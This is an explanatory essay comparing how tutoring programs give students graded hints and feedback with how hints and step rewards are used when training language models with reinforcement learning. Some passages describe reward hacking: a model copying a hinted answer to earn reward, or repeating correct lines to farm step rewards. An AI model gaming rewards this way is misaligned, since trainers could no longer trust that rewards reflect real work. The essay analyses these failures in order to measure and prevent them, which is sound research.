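# How much help an overseer should give a model it is trying to correct

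## The question, and how tutors and overseers give help

Corrective feedback is information about a piece of work that helps whoever did it do better next time. Teachers give it to students, and tutoring programs have done so since the late 1960s. The people and programs that train language models, the systems behind chatbots, now give it to models. A model's overseer is the person or AI system that judges its work and gives this feedback. How much feedback an overseer should give is an open problem. Tutoring researchers have studied the same problem in human students for decades, and have often tested what the students could do after the help ended.

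Suppose a solver, human or machine, faces the equation x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0 and writes three lines:

x⁴ − 3x² = −1

x²(x² − 3) = −1

x² = −1 or x² − 3 = −1, so x = ±√2

The first two lines are sound. The third treats a product equal to −1 as though it were equal to zero, and putting √2 back into the equation gives −1 where there should be 0. An overseer who notices has at least six ways to respond:

1. A score: 0 out of 1.
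2. A mark on the third line, without comment.
3. A general hint: the equation contains only x² and its square, so try substituting t = x².
4. An explanation: if a product is zero, one of its factors must be zero, but a product of −1 forces nothing of the kind.
5. A partial solution: t² − 3t + 1 = 0, which gives t = (3 ± √5)/2.
6. The answer: x = ±(√5 + 1)/2 and x = ±(√5 − 1)/2.

The list is only roughly ordered from less help to more, because the explanation covers what went wrong, while the hint and the partial solution cover what to do next. A solver could fully understand the explanation and still be stuck. Kurt VanLehn's survey of tutoring programs, *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), treats error-specific feedback and next-step hints as separate services, because a program needs a catalogue of typical errors for the first and a way of choosing the next step for the second. In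 *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave hints to language models in training and ranked four kinds by how much of the answer each discloses: an abstract cue, the first quarter of a worked solution, an explanation, and the answer itself. Their explanation ranks above the partial solution because it starts from the correct answer and justifies it. An explanation of the solver's error, like the one in the list, may disclose far less.

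### How a step-based tutor works

VanLehn describes tutoring programs as running two loops. The outer loop chooses a task, and the inner loop runs once for each step of the task. A step is an action on the screen that moves the task forward, such as entering a line of algebra, so each of the three lines above would be one step. Most homework services on the web have no inner loop, because the student works on paper and enters only the final answer.

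Andes, a physics tutor tried out over five years at the United States Naval Academy, shows how the inner loop works. The student draws vectors, defines variables and types equations, and Andes immediately colours each entry green if it is correct and red if it is not (VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues, *The Andes Physics Tutoring System*, 2005). If the mistake looks careless, such as a missing unit, Andes also shows a message without being asked. If the student could learn something from the mistake, Andes only turns the entry red and waits, because what students learn may last longer when they fix errors themselves. The student can then click one button to ask what is wrong with the entry, or another to ask what to do next.

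Either request usually starts a hint sequence, a series of increasingly specific hints on one step. In one problem about a car on a slope, a student has written cos(20 deg) in an equation where sin(20 deg) belongs. The first hint, "Check your trigonometry," shows where the error is and would be enough for a student who had merely slipped. If the student clicks "Explain more," Andes gives the general formula for the component of a vector along an axis. If the student clicks again, Andes displays "Replace cos(20 deg) with sin(20 deg)," which leaves only the typing to do. LearnLab's *Hint sequence*, a glossary entry from a research centre on learning in Pittsburgh, calls this last item the bottom-out hint. The student can click "OK" at any earlier point to close the sequence and return to the problem.

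*Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, by Sale and Muldner, reproduces four hints that follow the same progression, from the geometry Cognitive Tutor, one of a family of tutors for school mathematics. The tutor first asks for the radius of circle A, then how to calculate it from the diameter. It then states that a radius is half a diameter, and finally gives the value, 46.5.

Andes also keeps a running score. Its designers gave the final answer little weight in that score, because with help this good, students almost always got it right. A correct answer is weak evidence that the student could have produced it alone when a bottom-out hint was two clicks away.

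### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven, who work on Cognitive Tutors, named the underlying problem in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as the question of when instruction should give students help and when it should withhold help. Students who get little help have to construct knowledge for themselves, which is good for them if they manage it, but they may flounder and waste time. More help gives them information they would never have generated, but they may engage less and form no lasting memory of it.

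VanLehn's survey has reasons both for giving help and for withholding it. The practical case for giving it is strong, because a student who sees red marks and can get no hints often guesses repeatedly and then gives up. Withholding help gives students practice at correcting their own faulty knowledge, which, like debugging a program, means finding evidence of a fault, locating it and repairing it. VanLehn expects that the more of this work students do with the tutor, the better they will do it without the tutor. A tutor that goes straight to the repair removes that practice, even if it explains the repair clearly.

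Educators have long disagreed about how much help to give students, with some favouring direct instruction and others discovery. Koedinger and Aleven expected neither side to be right. They proposed specifying the dimensions along which assistance varies, then measuring which level of each works best given the goal of the instruction and what the student already knows. If they are right, no single amount of help is best for everyone. For example, suggesting the substitution t = x² could get a beginner unstuck but do for a stronger student the one piece of thinking the exercise was meant to practise.

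### How training corrects a language model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. In the form of training that matters most here, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

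Most of the experiments with hints use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, or a close relative of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets the method out compactly. The model produces a group of rollouts on the same question, and each rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

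If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right rollouts more probable and those in the wrong rollouts less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if one of the six failures were the faulty solution above, its two correct lines would receive the same −0.58 as the bad one.

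If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards therefore needs a group with both successes and failures, and the model's success rate on a question determines how often it gets one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the questions most likely to extend a model's ability often supply no signal.

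Trainers get round this by adding a hint to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts to write. Some rollouts may then succeed on a question that the model would otherwise always fail, so the group contains both successes and failures. The change to the prompt can be small. The two training templates in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) are identical except for one line before the question, which contains the hint.

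The hints look much like a tutor's. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) gives hints for an algebra problem in which a² appears alongside its reciprocal. They suggest noticing the terms shared by the condition and the expression, looking for a factorisation, and then trying the substitution x = a²/4. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) have a model write hints at three levels, from the key concept up to substantial guidance. They instruct it never to reveal the final answer, so the sequence stops short of a bottom-out hint.

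In use, the model sees only the question, without the hint line. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that practice on hinted questions leads the model to internalise the reasoning. This needs testing, because the training update raises the probability of a correct solution given the question and the hint together. The formula for the advantage does not refer to the question alone, so any improvement without the hint has to come from how the model generalises.

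Hints also help a model that nobody is training, but only with the current answer. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, includes forty with hints from the person who posed them. *Puzzling-Bench* reports that removing those hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0 points. Nearly all of the drop came from puzzles with two or more hints. The test did not change either model's weights, so neither would keep the benefit in a new conversation without the hints. To correct a model, an overseer has to change what it does when the prompt contains no help.

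Trainers can aim for a lasting change and get only a temporary one. In an experiment from *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trainers wrote each problem's setup into the prompt as a hint and included it less and less often until it was gone. The model used the hint while it was available, and the share of setup claims it stated rose from 55% to 92%. After the hint was gone, the model finished 0.09 points above a comparison model trained without it, which is no detectable gain (interval −1.38 to +1.75).

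### Measuring what remains

Three scores distinguish these cases, for a student or a model: the score before any help, the score with help available, and the score on a later test with no hints or feedback. Lasting improvement is the rise from the first score to the third. Dependence is the fall from the second score to the third, on tasks of equal difficulty. A learner shows both when the third score is between the other two, above the first and below the second.

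Sale and Muldner's experiment with an algebra tutor followed the usual design for studies of students. Fifty undergraduates took a paper test, worked for up to forty minutes with a tutor that offered hints, and then took a second paper test that differed from the first only in the names of the variables. Scores could rise from practice alone, so such studies compare groups that received different help. A test on the same afternoon is also weak evidence of what students will remember a month later. A model whose weights stay fixed does not forget, but later training can overwrite what it learned, so corrections to models may not last either.

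*AhaBench* (2026) applies the same subtraction to models. Each model solves a series of story puzzles with its earlier solved puzzles in the prompt, while the hint for the current puzzle shrinks to nothing. Hints raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by an average of 50.06 points over its score without hints or earlier puzzles. It kept 12.57 of those points once the hints were gone, and was the only model whose remaining gain was clearly above zero. The lost points are the benchmark's "withdrawal gap", which ranged from 36.1 to 52.2 points across models. No weights changed, so even the gain Qwen kept depended on the earlier puzzles in its prompt.

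Models trained with hints can also come to depend on them. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) tested models on the questions they had trained on, with and without the hint, and counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Without the hint, the share of questions solved fell by 21.33% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 8.13% for one with 4 billion, even though training had mixed in questions without hints to prevent this.

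Xia and colleagues propose an earlier warning called hint reliance. It is the log probability of a correct attempt the model made with the hint, given the question and hint, minus the log probability of the same attempt given the question alone. A result near zero means that the model could well have written the same solution without the hint. They contrast the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" with one that writes out the factors. On the quartic above, suggesting t = x² would probably score low, and giving the two values of t would probably score high. Hint reliance predicts whether an improvement will last, but only an unaided test can confirm the prediction.

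Students game a tutoring system when they get correct answers by exploiting its feedback and help instead of learning the material. Sale and Muldner describe the most common form, in which the student clicks through the hints without reading them and copies the bottom-out hint. VanLehn also describes rapid guessing until an entry turns green. The tutor's log shows the first as hint requests too close together for reading and the second as bursts of wrong entries. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, draw on an older distinction between instrumental help-seeking, in which the student asks for just enough help to stay in control of the task, and executive help-seeking, in which the student hands the task over. A log records what the student did, but the purpose has to be inferred. Some students who skip to the last hint may then study it as a worked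 example, so gaming and failure to learn need to be measured separately.

For models, the nearest counterpart is reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the trainers did not intend. The parallel is imperfect because a student decides when to click for a hint, while the trainer sets the rule for when a model in training receives one. The model can therefore exploit mostly the reward. If the prompt contains the answer and the reward depends only on the final line, a copied answer and a derived one both earn 1. An overseer can measure the problem by counting how many rewarded rollouts fail a separate check of the working.

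Transfer means applying what was learned in training to different tasks or settings. For example, someone who has learned to substitute t = x² in quartics might be tested on x⁶ − 3x³ + 1 = 0, where the useful substitution is t = x³. Xia and colleagues use the word more loosely, for success that carries over from a hinted question to the same question without its hint. Researchers who study learning would usually call that an unaided test, not transfer, because the task has not changed.

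### Three choices inside "how much help"

"More help" can mean finer-grained feedback, a more revealing hint, or help that comes more often and continues for longer. An overseer can set these separately. The mark on the third line of the faulty solution is finer-grained than the score, but it reveals nothing about t = x². The full answer reveals everything without pointing to a particular line. A bottom-out hint in Andes gives away one whole step and leaves the rest of the problem to the student.

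Feedback can be finer than a single step. In VanLehn's example, a car accelerates steadily from rest, and a student types one equation stating that distance equals half the final velocity times the time. The equation combines three pieces of knowledge, about the initial velocity, the average velocity and the distance travelled, so a red mark on it does not show which piece the student got wrong. In model training, outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, as the right-or-wrong reward of GRPO does. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, as Andes does.

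How much a hint reveals can depend on the learner's recent record. VanLehn describes a tutor called Quadratic, which gives hints in sequences of five. If a student needed the fourth hint last time, the tutor starts at the third next time; if the second was enough, it starts at the first. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, do something similar with an AI overseer that shows a model in training a longer or shorter opening of the reference solution. They warn that every rollout may fail if the hint is too weak, and every rollout may succeed if it is too strong. Either way, the group yields no signal because it has no mix of successes and failures. Even when a strong hint produces a mixed group, the model may succeed without learning to solve the problem alone.

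Tutors differ most widely over timing. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor marks each step immediately and adds a hint after two errors in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, gives no feedback until the student submits the work. Sherlock, which trains Air Force technicians to find faults in electronics, holds its comments until the end unless the student is about to cause serious damage. A tutor may also fade its help, withdrawing it gradually as the student improves. People who train models face the same decisions when they choose which questions get hints and when in training to stop giving them.

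Successful systems usually combine several of these settings. The overseer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments varies the content of its hints, how much of a solution they show and how often general advice appears in the prompt, so beating plain reinforcement learning does not by itself show which of these caused the improvement. VanLehn and colleagues had the same difficulty with Andes. They thought it was effective mainly because it worked at the level of individual steps, but acknowledged that they did not know which of its many features was responsible.

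## What the mathematics says about the right amount of help

### The assistance formula

In 2008 Koedinger, Pavlik, McLaren and Aleven turned the assistance dilemma into a fraction. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, write it as:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] ÷ [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the probability that the student succeeds at an exercise during instruction. Sb and Fb are the benefits of a success and a failure, measured by how much the student learns, and Sc and Fc are their costs, usually in time. The top of the fraction is the average learning per attempt and the bottom is the average time per attempt, so L is learning per minute. LearnLab's *Assistance* defines assistance, for practical purposes, as the probability of good performance during training, so more help means a higher P.

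Suppose a success teaches 4 units and takes one minute, while a failure teaches 1 unit and takes three minutes. L is 0.33 when P is 0, 1.25 when P is 0.5 and 4 when P is 1, so the tutor should give as much help as it can. With other fixed numbers, giving no help could be best, but a middle level never could. L either always rises or always falls as P increases, because its slope has the same sign as Sb × Fc − Fb × Sc at every value of P.

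A middle level can be best only if some of the four quantities change with the amount of help. The likeliest to change is Sb, because a student who types in a bottom-out hint has probably learned less than one who worked the step out. Suppose a success now teaches 10 × (1 − P) units and everything else stays as before:

| P | Learned from a success | Average learning | Average minutes | Learning per minute |
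|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The best P is about 0.61. An attempt at P = 0.6 teaches no more than one at 0.3, but it takes less time on average because fewer attempts fail. Above the best P, success comes so easily that it teaches little. The best P depends on how long attempts take. If a failure took one minute instead of three, it would be 0.45, and if a failure took nine minutes, it would be 0.73.

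An overseer who wants to use the formula therefore has to measure how quickly the benefit of a success shrinks as help increases, since that decides whether there is a peak in the middle, and then how much longer a failure takes than a success. The overseer has to measure the benefits of success and failure with a later unaided test, because performance during the lesson only gives P. Even then, P is a crude measure of help. A tutor could get a student to 90% by choosing easier problems or by displaying the answers, and those two methods are unlikely to have the same Sb.

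Researchers have come closest to estimating these numbers for vocabulary. In *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, Eglington and Pavlik (2020) had 132 people learn Japanese–English word pairs. They varied the number of repetitions, the gaps between them and the delay before a second session, and estimated how successes and failures each affect later recall. A failed attempt took about nine seconds, including four spent reading the correction, and successful recall was faster for better-known words. They then simulated students who had 22 minutes to learn 30 words and were tested three days later. A program always chose the word whose estimated chance of recall was closest to, but below, a set threshold. The best threshold was 0.94, whereas earlier simulations by other researchers, which ignored how long each attempt takes, had favoured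 0.40.

Eglington and Pavlik then tested five thresholds and one fixed schedule on 291 people. The 0.86 and 0.94 groups later recalled 48% and 47% of the words, significantly more than the groups at 0.40, at 0.98 or on the fixed schedule. The groups at 0.70, 0.86 and 0.94 did not differ significantly, and the 0.98 group had only 16 people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that very hard and very easy practice both waste time than it is for any exact optimum. It also varied difficulty through the choice of word and used no hints.

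Their own equation for the value of practice differs slightly from the assistance formula because it divides gain by time separately for successes and failures, then averages the two ratios. For the row with P = 0.6 in the table, that gives 2.53 units per minute. But a hundred such attempts would yield 280 units in 180 minutes, or 1.56 per minute, which matches the assistance formula. The experimental result does not depend on this difference, because the simulations counted the words that students remembered after a fixed amount of practice.

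The best setting also changes as the student learns. Anderson and Pavlik (2008), in *Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice*, found that the most efficient gap between repetitions of a word grows as the word becomes stable in memory. Researchers mostly lacked such numbers for other kinds of help. Pavlik and Koedinger had a fitted model for the spacing of practice and were making progress on the mix of worked examples and problems, but they listed the timing of feedback among the dimensions that still needed a fitted model.

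### The chance of a mixed group

For a model trained with GRPO, part of the calculation needs no experiment. Suppose each rollout on a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed, so:

probability of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

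With eight rollouts, this is about 0.08 at p = 0.01, 0.57 at p = 0.1, 0.99 at p = 0.5 and 0.34 at p = 0.95. The learning signal therefore weakens with too little or too much help. The expression is symmetric in p and 1 − p, and its second derivative is negative between 0 and 1, so it has a single peak at p = 0.5.

For small p, the probability of a mixed group is close to G × p, so a trainer can raise it by increasing either G or p. At p = 0.01, going from eight rollouts to 32 raises the probability from 0.08 to about 0.28 but takes four times the compute. A hint that raises p to 0.1 increases it to 0.57 with only eight rollouts. If p is exactly zero, extra rollouts don't increase the probability.

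The peak is broad: with eight rollouts, any p from 0.25 to 0.75 produces a mixed group at least 90% of the time, so the hint doesn't need fine tuning. How evenly the group splits also matters little. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, and the squares of the eight advantages average 1, as they do in any mixed group. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* therefore compares the process to a gate that opens only for a mixed group. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, so a lopsided group also produces a smaller update, but the peak stays at 0.5.

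A trainer who looks only at the average success rate can miss questions that are too hard or too easy to teach the model much. Suppose half of the questions have p = 0.05 and the other half have p = 0.95. The average is the ideal 0.5, but eight attempts at any one question include both successes and failures only 34% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern at step 100 of a mathematics run, even though their AI overseer was already adjusting the hint for each problem. Of 2,560 problems with eight attempts each, 575 failed every time and 156 succeeded every time, so 28.6% taught the model nothing. If every problem had been at p = 0.5, the figure would have been below 1%.

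The same symmetry limits how far a hint should raise the success rate. If the model solves 30% of its attempts unaided, a hint that raises the rate to 60% makes mixed groups more likely, but one that raises it to 80% makes them less likely than no hint. The threshold is 70%, which is one minus the unaided rate. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole class of tasks, assuming the advice raises the success rate of every task equally. Once the unaided rate reaches 50%, any further help weakens the signal.

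The best hint also has to change during training. If a hint gives the model p = 0.5 today and the model improves until the same hint gives p = 0.95, the chance of a mixed group falls from 0.99 to 0.34. This arithmetic shows why hints should fade as the model improves, without any theory of how models learn.

But neither 0.5 nor 0.94 is right in general. The vocabulary learners did best with a high threshold because their failures were slow and taught them no more than successes did. GRPO needs failures as much as successes. An overseer who chose a model's hints to match the learners' threshold of 0.94 would lose about three-fifths of the groups that contain both.

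The calculation also doesn't measure how the model performs without help. If suggesting t = x² and revealing one of the two values of t both brought the model to p = 0.5 on the quartic equation, the two hints would get the same score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the signal under the hinted prompt. If they followed it literally, they would include a useful hint in every prompt. Instead, they limit how often their general advice appears because they fear the model would come to rely on it.

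### Hint reliance and the bound on unaided success

Xia and colleagues try to fill this gap with hint reliance, which compares how probable a correct solution is with and without the hint. Their theorem, which takes only a few lines to prove, relates a hint's average reliance to the model's unaided success rate.

Let p_h be the model's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. The probability of writing a particular correct solution equals the probability of succeeding at all, times the share of that solution among the successes. Call this share a when the hint is present and b when it is absent. Then:

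reliance of one solution = log[(p_h × a) ÷ (p × b)] = log(p_h ÷ p) + log(a ÷ b)

Now average over the correct solutions that the model writes with the hint. The first term is the same for all of them. The average of the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

average reliance = log(p_h ÷ p) + divergence

The divergence cannot be negative. Since log x is never more than x − 1, the average of log(b ÷ a) is at most the average of (b ÷ a) − 1. Averaging means multiplying each term by its share a and adding, which gives the sum of the b's minus the sum of the a's. Each set of shares adds up to at most 1 over these solutions, and the a's add up to exactly 1, so the result is zero or less. Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is zero or more. The average reliance is therefore at least log(p_h ÷ p), and rearranging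 gives the bound:

p ≥ p_h × exp(−average reliance)

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint whose average reliance is 2, its unaided success rate is at least 0.5 × 0.135, or about 0.068. If the average reliance were 0.5, the unaided success rate would be at least 0.30.

Xia and colleagues read the theorem as showing that lower reliance means stronger transfer from hinted to unaided success. The algebra is correct, but p is the model's unaided success rate before the update, which depends on the model and the question, not on the choice of hint. Suppose the model solves a question 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with either of two hints, whose reliances are 4.2 and 12. The theorem guarantees an unaided rate of at least 0.75% for the first hint and at least 0.0003% for the second, but the actual rate is 1% in both cases. The theorem contains no training step, so it cannot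 be used to predict which hint would leave the model better at the question after training.

We can, however, work out the divergences from the two reliances. Both hints have the same first term, log 50, or 3.9, so their divergences are 0.3 and 8.1. With the first hint, the model mostly writes correct solutions that it would occasionally have found alone, while with the second it writes solutions that it would almost never have produced. It is reasonable to expect training on the first kind to carry over better, since the model only needs to do more often what it already does sometimes. This is a hypothesis about generalisation that has to be tested by experiment. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a penalty on reliance scored somewhat higher unaided than models trained without it.

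The first term creates its own difficulty because it is largest for the questions that most need help. If a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, any hint that raises its success rate to 50% must have a reliance of at least log 500, about 6.2, however it is worded. Penalising total reliance heavily would therefore favour hints that don't help the model enough, or questions that hardly needed a hint.

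In training, Xia and colleagues do not use the total. They divide the reliance of each solution by its length in tokens, because long solutions would otherwise accumulate large totals. The reward for a hint is then:

reward = probability of a mixed group × exp(−reliance per token ÷ 0.3)

The program that writes the hints gets no extra credit for a negative reliance, and it receives a fixed penalty for a hint that reveals the answer. Dividing the reliance by the number of tokens largely removes the difficulty with hard questions. For example, a reliance of 6.2 over 500 tokens is 0.012 per token, which reduces the reward by only 4%.

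Averaging reliance per token also removes the guarantee, because the theorem is about totals. In the earlier case, with p_h = 0.5 and a reliance of 2, suppose every solution is 400 tokens long. Using the per-token figure of 0.005 in the bound would give an unaided success rate of at least 0.4975, but the theorem guarantees only 0.068. The two measures can also rank hints differently. A hint with a total reliance of 6 over 200 tokens has a lower total but a higher per-token rate than one with 9 over 600 tokens. The training reward is better understood as a rule of thumb inspired by the theorem than as an application of it.

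Reliance also depends on how the hint is introduced. Xia and colleagues noticed that a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" increased it, because the model then began its solutions with "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write without one. This could happen even if the reasoning that followed was identical. They now append the hint to the question without an introductory phrase, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who measures reliance.

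### Rewards for single steps

An overseer can also leave the prompt alone and reward good steps along the way, which psychologists and machine-learning researchers call shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm describe a well-known failure of shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The program was very unlikely to reach the goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it. At first they didn't penalize riding away, and the program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, earning reward while it rode towards the goal and losing nothing while it rode away.

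Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their setting is a task in which a learner moves from state to state and tries to maximise its total reward, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each state. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ be:

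extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding this reward never changes which policies are best. When γ = 1, the extra rewards along a path add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once. If all endings have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(start) for every path, and adding the same constant to every policy's total doesn't change their order. When γ is below 1, the discounted terms cancel in the same way.

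For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding ten metres closer would then earn 10 and riding ten metres away would lose 10, so a lap would earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward that cannot take this form, there is some task in which adding it makes every best policy under the new rewards suboptimal under the old ones. Other bonuses may still be harmless, but an overseer who knows nothing more about the task has no guarantee that they are.

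For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Suppose an overseer marking the quartic gave a reward of 0.2 for each correct line and 1 for the correct answer. The model could write x⁴ − 3x² = −1, move the 1 back to the left, and keep repeating these two steps. Every line would be correct, and six of them would earn more than the answer. If the overseer instead scored the whole solution so far and rewarded only the change in that score, moving the 1 back and forth would earn nothing overall. Substituting t = x² might raise the score from 0.1 to 0.4 and earn 0.3, and undoing the substitution would lose the same 0.3.

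The score need not be accurate, because the theorem holds for any Φ. A poor judge of partial solutions could slow learning but would not change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an estimate of the reward still obtainable from each state, which for a right-or-wrong task is the chance of finishing correctly. The guarantee fails if the judge's last score counts towards the total, because a wrong answer that the judge rates highly then earns more than one it rates poorly. Setting the potential of every finished solution to zero prevents this.

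This protection has a drawback in GRPO. When the bonuses for each rollout add up to the same constant, subtracting the group's mean removes them, so a group in which every rollout fails still gives no signal. To benefit from the bonuses, the trainer has to credit steps individually. But if each step is credited only with its immediate bonus, and not with the rewards that follow, the bonuses no longer cancel and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

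## Classroom and laboratory experiments on how closely to guide a student

Tutoring researchers long assumed that finer-grained feedback teaches more. They expected a program that responds only to final answers to raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a program that responds to each step by about 1.0, and a human tutor by about 2.0. These numbers are effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group. An effect size of 1.0 moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

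VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, checked these beliefs. It found that human tutors were much less effective than people believed, with an effect size of 0.79, and that step-based programs almost matched them, at 0.76.

The figure of 2.0 came from two dissertations by students of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom. The tutored students in those studies also had to score 90% on each unit before moving on. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D’Mello and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of the tutoring alone by subtracting 1.06, the effect of a similar rule without tutors, from the total effect of 1.91. That leaves 0.85, close to VanLehn's figure.

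### VanLehn's ten comparisons

VanLehn classified tutoring by how finely the tutor can respond to a student's work. Answer-based tutors give feedback and hints only on the final answer, and step-based tutors such as Andes respond to each step. Substep-based tutors discuss the reasoning behind a step, usually in typed dialogue, and human tutors can interrupt at any point.

He reviewed experiments in science, engineering and mathematics, with adults as the human tutors. "No tutoring" meant that students learned the same content some other way, for example from a textbook. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, count 54 comparisons of step-based or substep-based systems with untutored groups in the review, from 28 evaluations. The answer-based figure comes from a 1991 review of 165 studies. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*,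 lists all ten pairings. Each cell below gives the mean effect size, followed in brackets by the number of effects and the share that were statistically significant:

| Kind of tutoring | Against no tutoring | Against answer-based | Against step-based | Against substep-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 (165; 40%) | – | – | – |
| Step-based | 0.76 (28; 68%) | 0.40 (2; 50%) | – | – |
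| Substep-based | 0.40 (26; 54%) | 0.32 (6; 33%) | 0.16 (11; 0%) | – |
| Human | 0.79 (10; 80%) | −0.04 (1; 0%) | 0.21 (10; 30%) | −0.12 (5; 0%) |

VanLehn concluded that moving from answers to steps helps, and that going finer adds little. He called this the interaction plateau.

The benefit of tutoring probably levels off rather than falls between step-based and substep-based tutors, despite the low substep figure of 0.40. When experimenters compared the two kinds directly, the substep-based tutors did slightly better, by 0.16. Kulik and Fletcher attribute the low figure to the control groups. In six reports, the comparison students mostly read text taken from the tutor or watched recordings of other students' sessions. All six evaluated substep-based tutors, and their mean effect was only 0.18. Against ordinary teaching, substep-based tutors averaged 0.63 in nine evaluations and step-based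 tutors 0.60 in 41. Pooling the nine with the six gives 0.45, close to VanLehn's 0.40.

This explanation also suggests that some of the benefit of tutoring comes from the content of the explanations, which students can get by reading. In two of the experiments VanLehn reviewed, students who only read a specially written text gained as much as tutored students and finished much sooner. VanLehn was unsure why, but suggested that the readers may have been less tired.

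In 2011, only two measured effects directly supported the claim that students learn more from a tutor that responds to each step of their work (step-based) than from one that responds only to their final answer (answer-based). VanLehn and his co-workers later tested the claim in university classes with OMRaaT, a step-based tutor for turning word problems into equations. Its students scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than students of an answer-based tutor, and 0.67 higher than a baseline group. The answer-based tutor ran on commercial software, so the two tutors may have differed in more than whether they responded to steps or answers.

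### Why finer feedback helps, and why it stops helping

VanLehn attributes the benefit of finer feedback to the student making fewer inferences between one chance for feedback and the next. In one of his examples, 40% of the apples in a basket have worms and, independently, 25% are rotten inside, and the student must find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot. The answer is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, but a student who overlooks the "no" gets 0.10. If the program marks only the answer, the student has to search the whole solution for the mistake. A step-based tutor could mark the line P(worm & rot) as wrong, and the human tutor in the example says, "Almost. Check your 'rot'."

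Suppose a problem takes twelve inferences and a student gets each one right 90% of the time. The student will get all twelve right only 28% of the time, and when the answer is wrong, the error could be in any of the twelve. With feedback after every three inferences, the student gets each group of three right 73% of the time, and an error has only three possible locations. Feedback on every inference would reduce the possible locations from three to one, a much smaller reduction than from twelve to three. Hints follow the same pattern, because a hint may help a student with the next few inferences but not with all twelve.

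LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* adds that good designers place steps close enough together that most students can get from each step to the next by the end of the homework. Once students can do that, questioning them about the reasoning between steps adds nothing. The plateau should therefore depend on the student as well as on how fine-grained the help is. If the steps are too far apart for a beginner, finer-grained help should still improve learning.

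GRPO has a similar problem because it penalises every step of a failed rollout equally. But after a failed attempt, a student can look for the error and fix it, which the training update does not do. Measuring how much step-level feedback helps a model therefore requires separate experiments.

### How flat the plateau is

*When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments on conceptual physics. Students wrote short essays on questions such as whether the Earth pulls on the Sun, and a tutor responded to each missing or incorrect step. The tutor was a person typing messages, one of two dialogue programs, or a program that displayed a written explanation. In the first two experiments, the four kinds of tutoring did not differ significantly, and all beat reading a textbook by about one standard deviation.

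The exception was that dialogue beat the written explanations by a large margin when students who had not taken college physics worked on material written for students who had. The advantage disappeared after the researchers rewrote the material for beginners. This result fits LearnLab's account, although the researchers had not predicted it.

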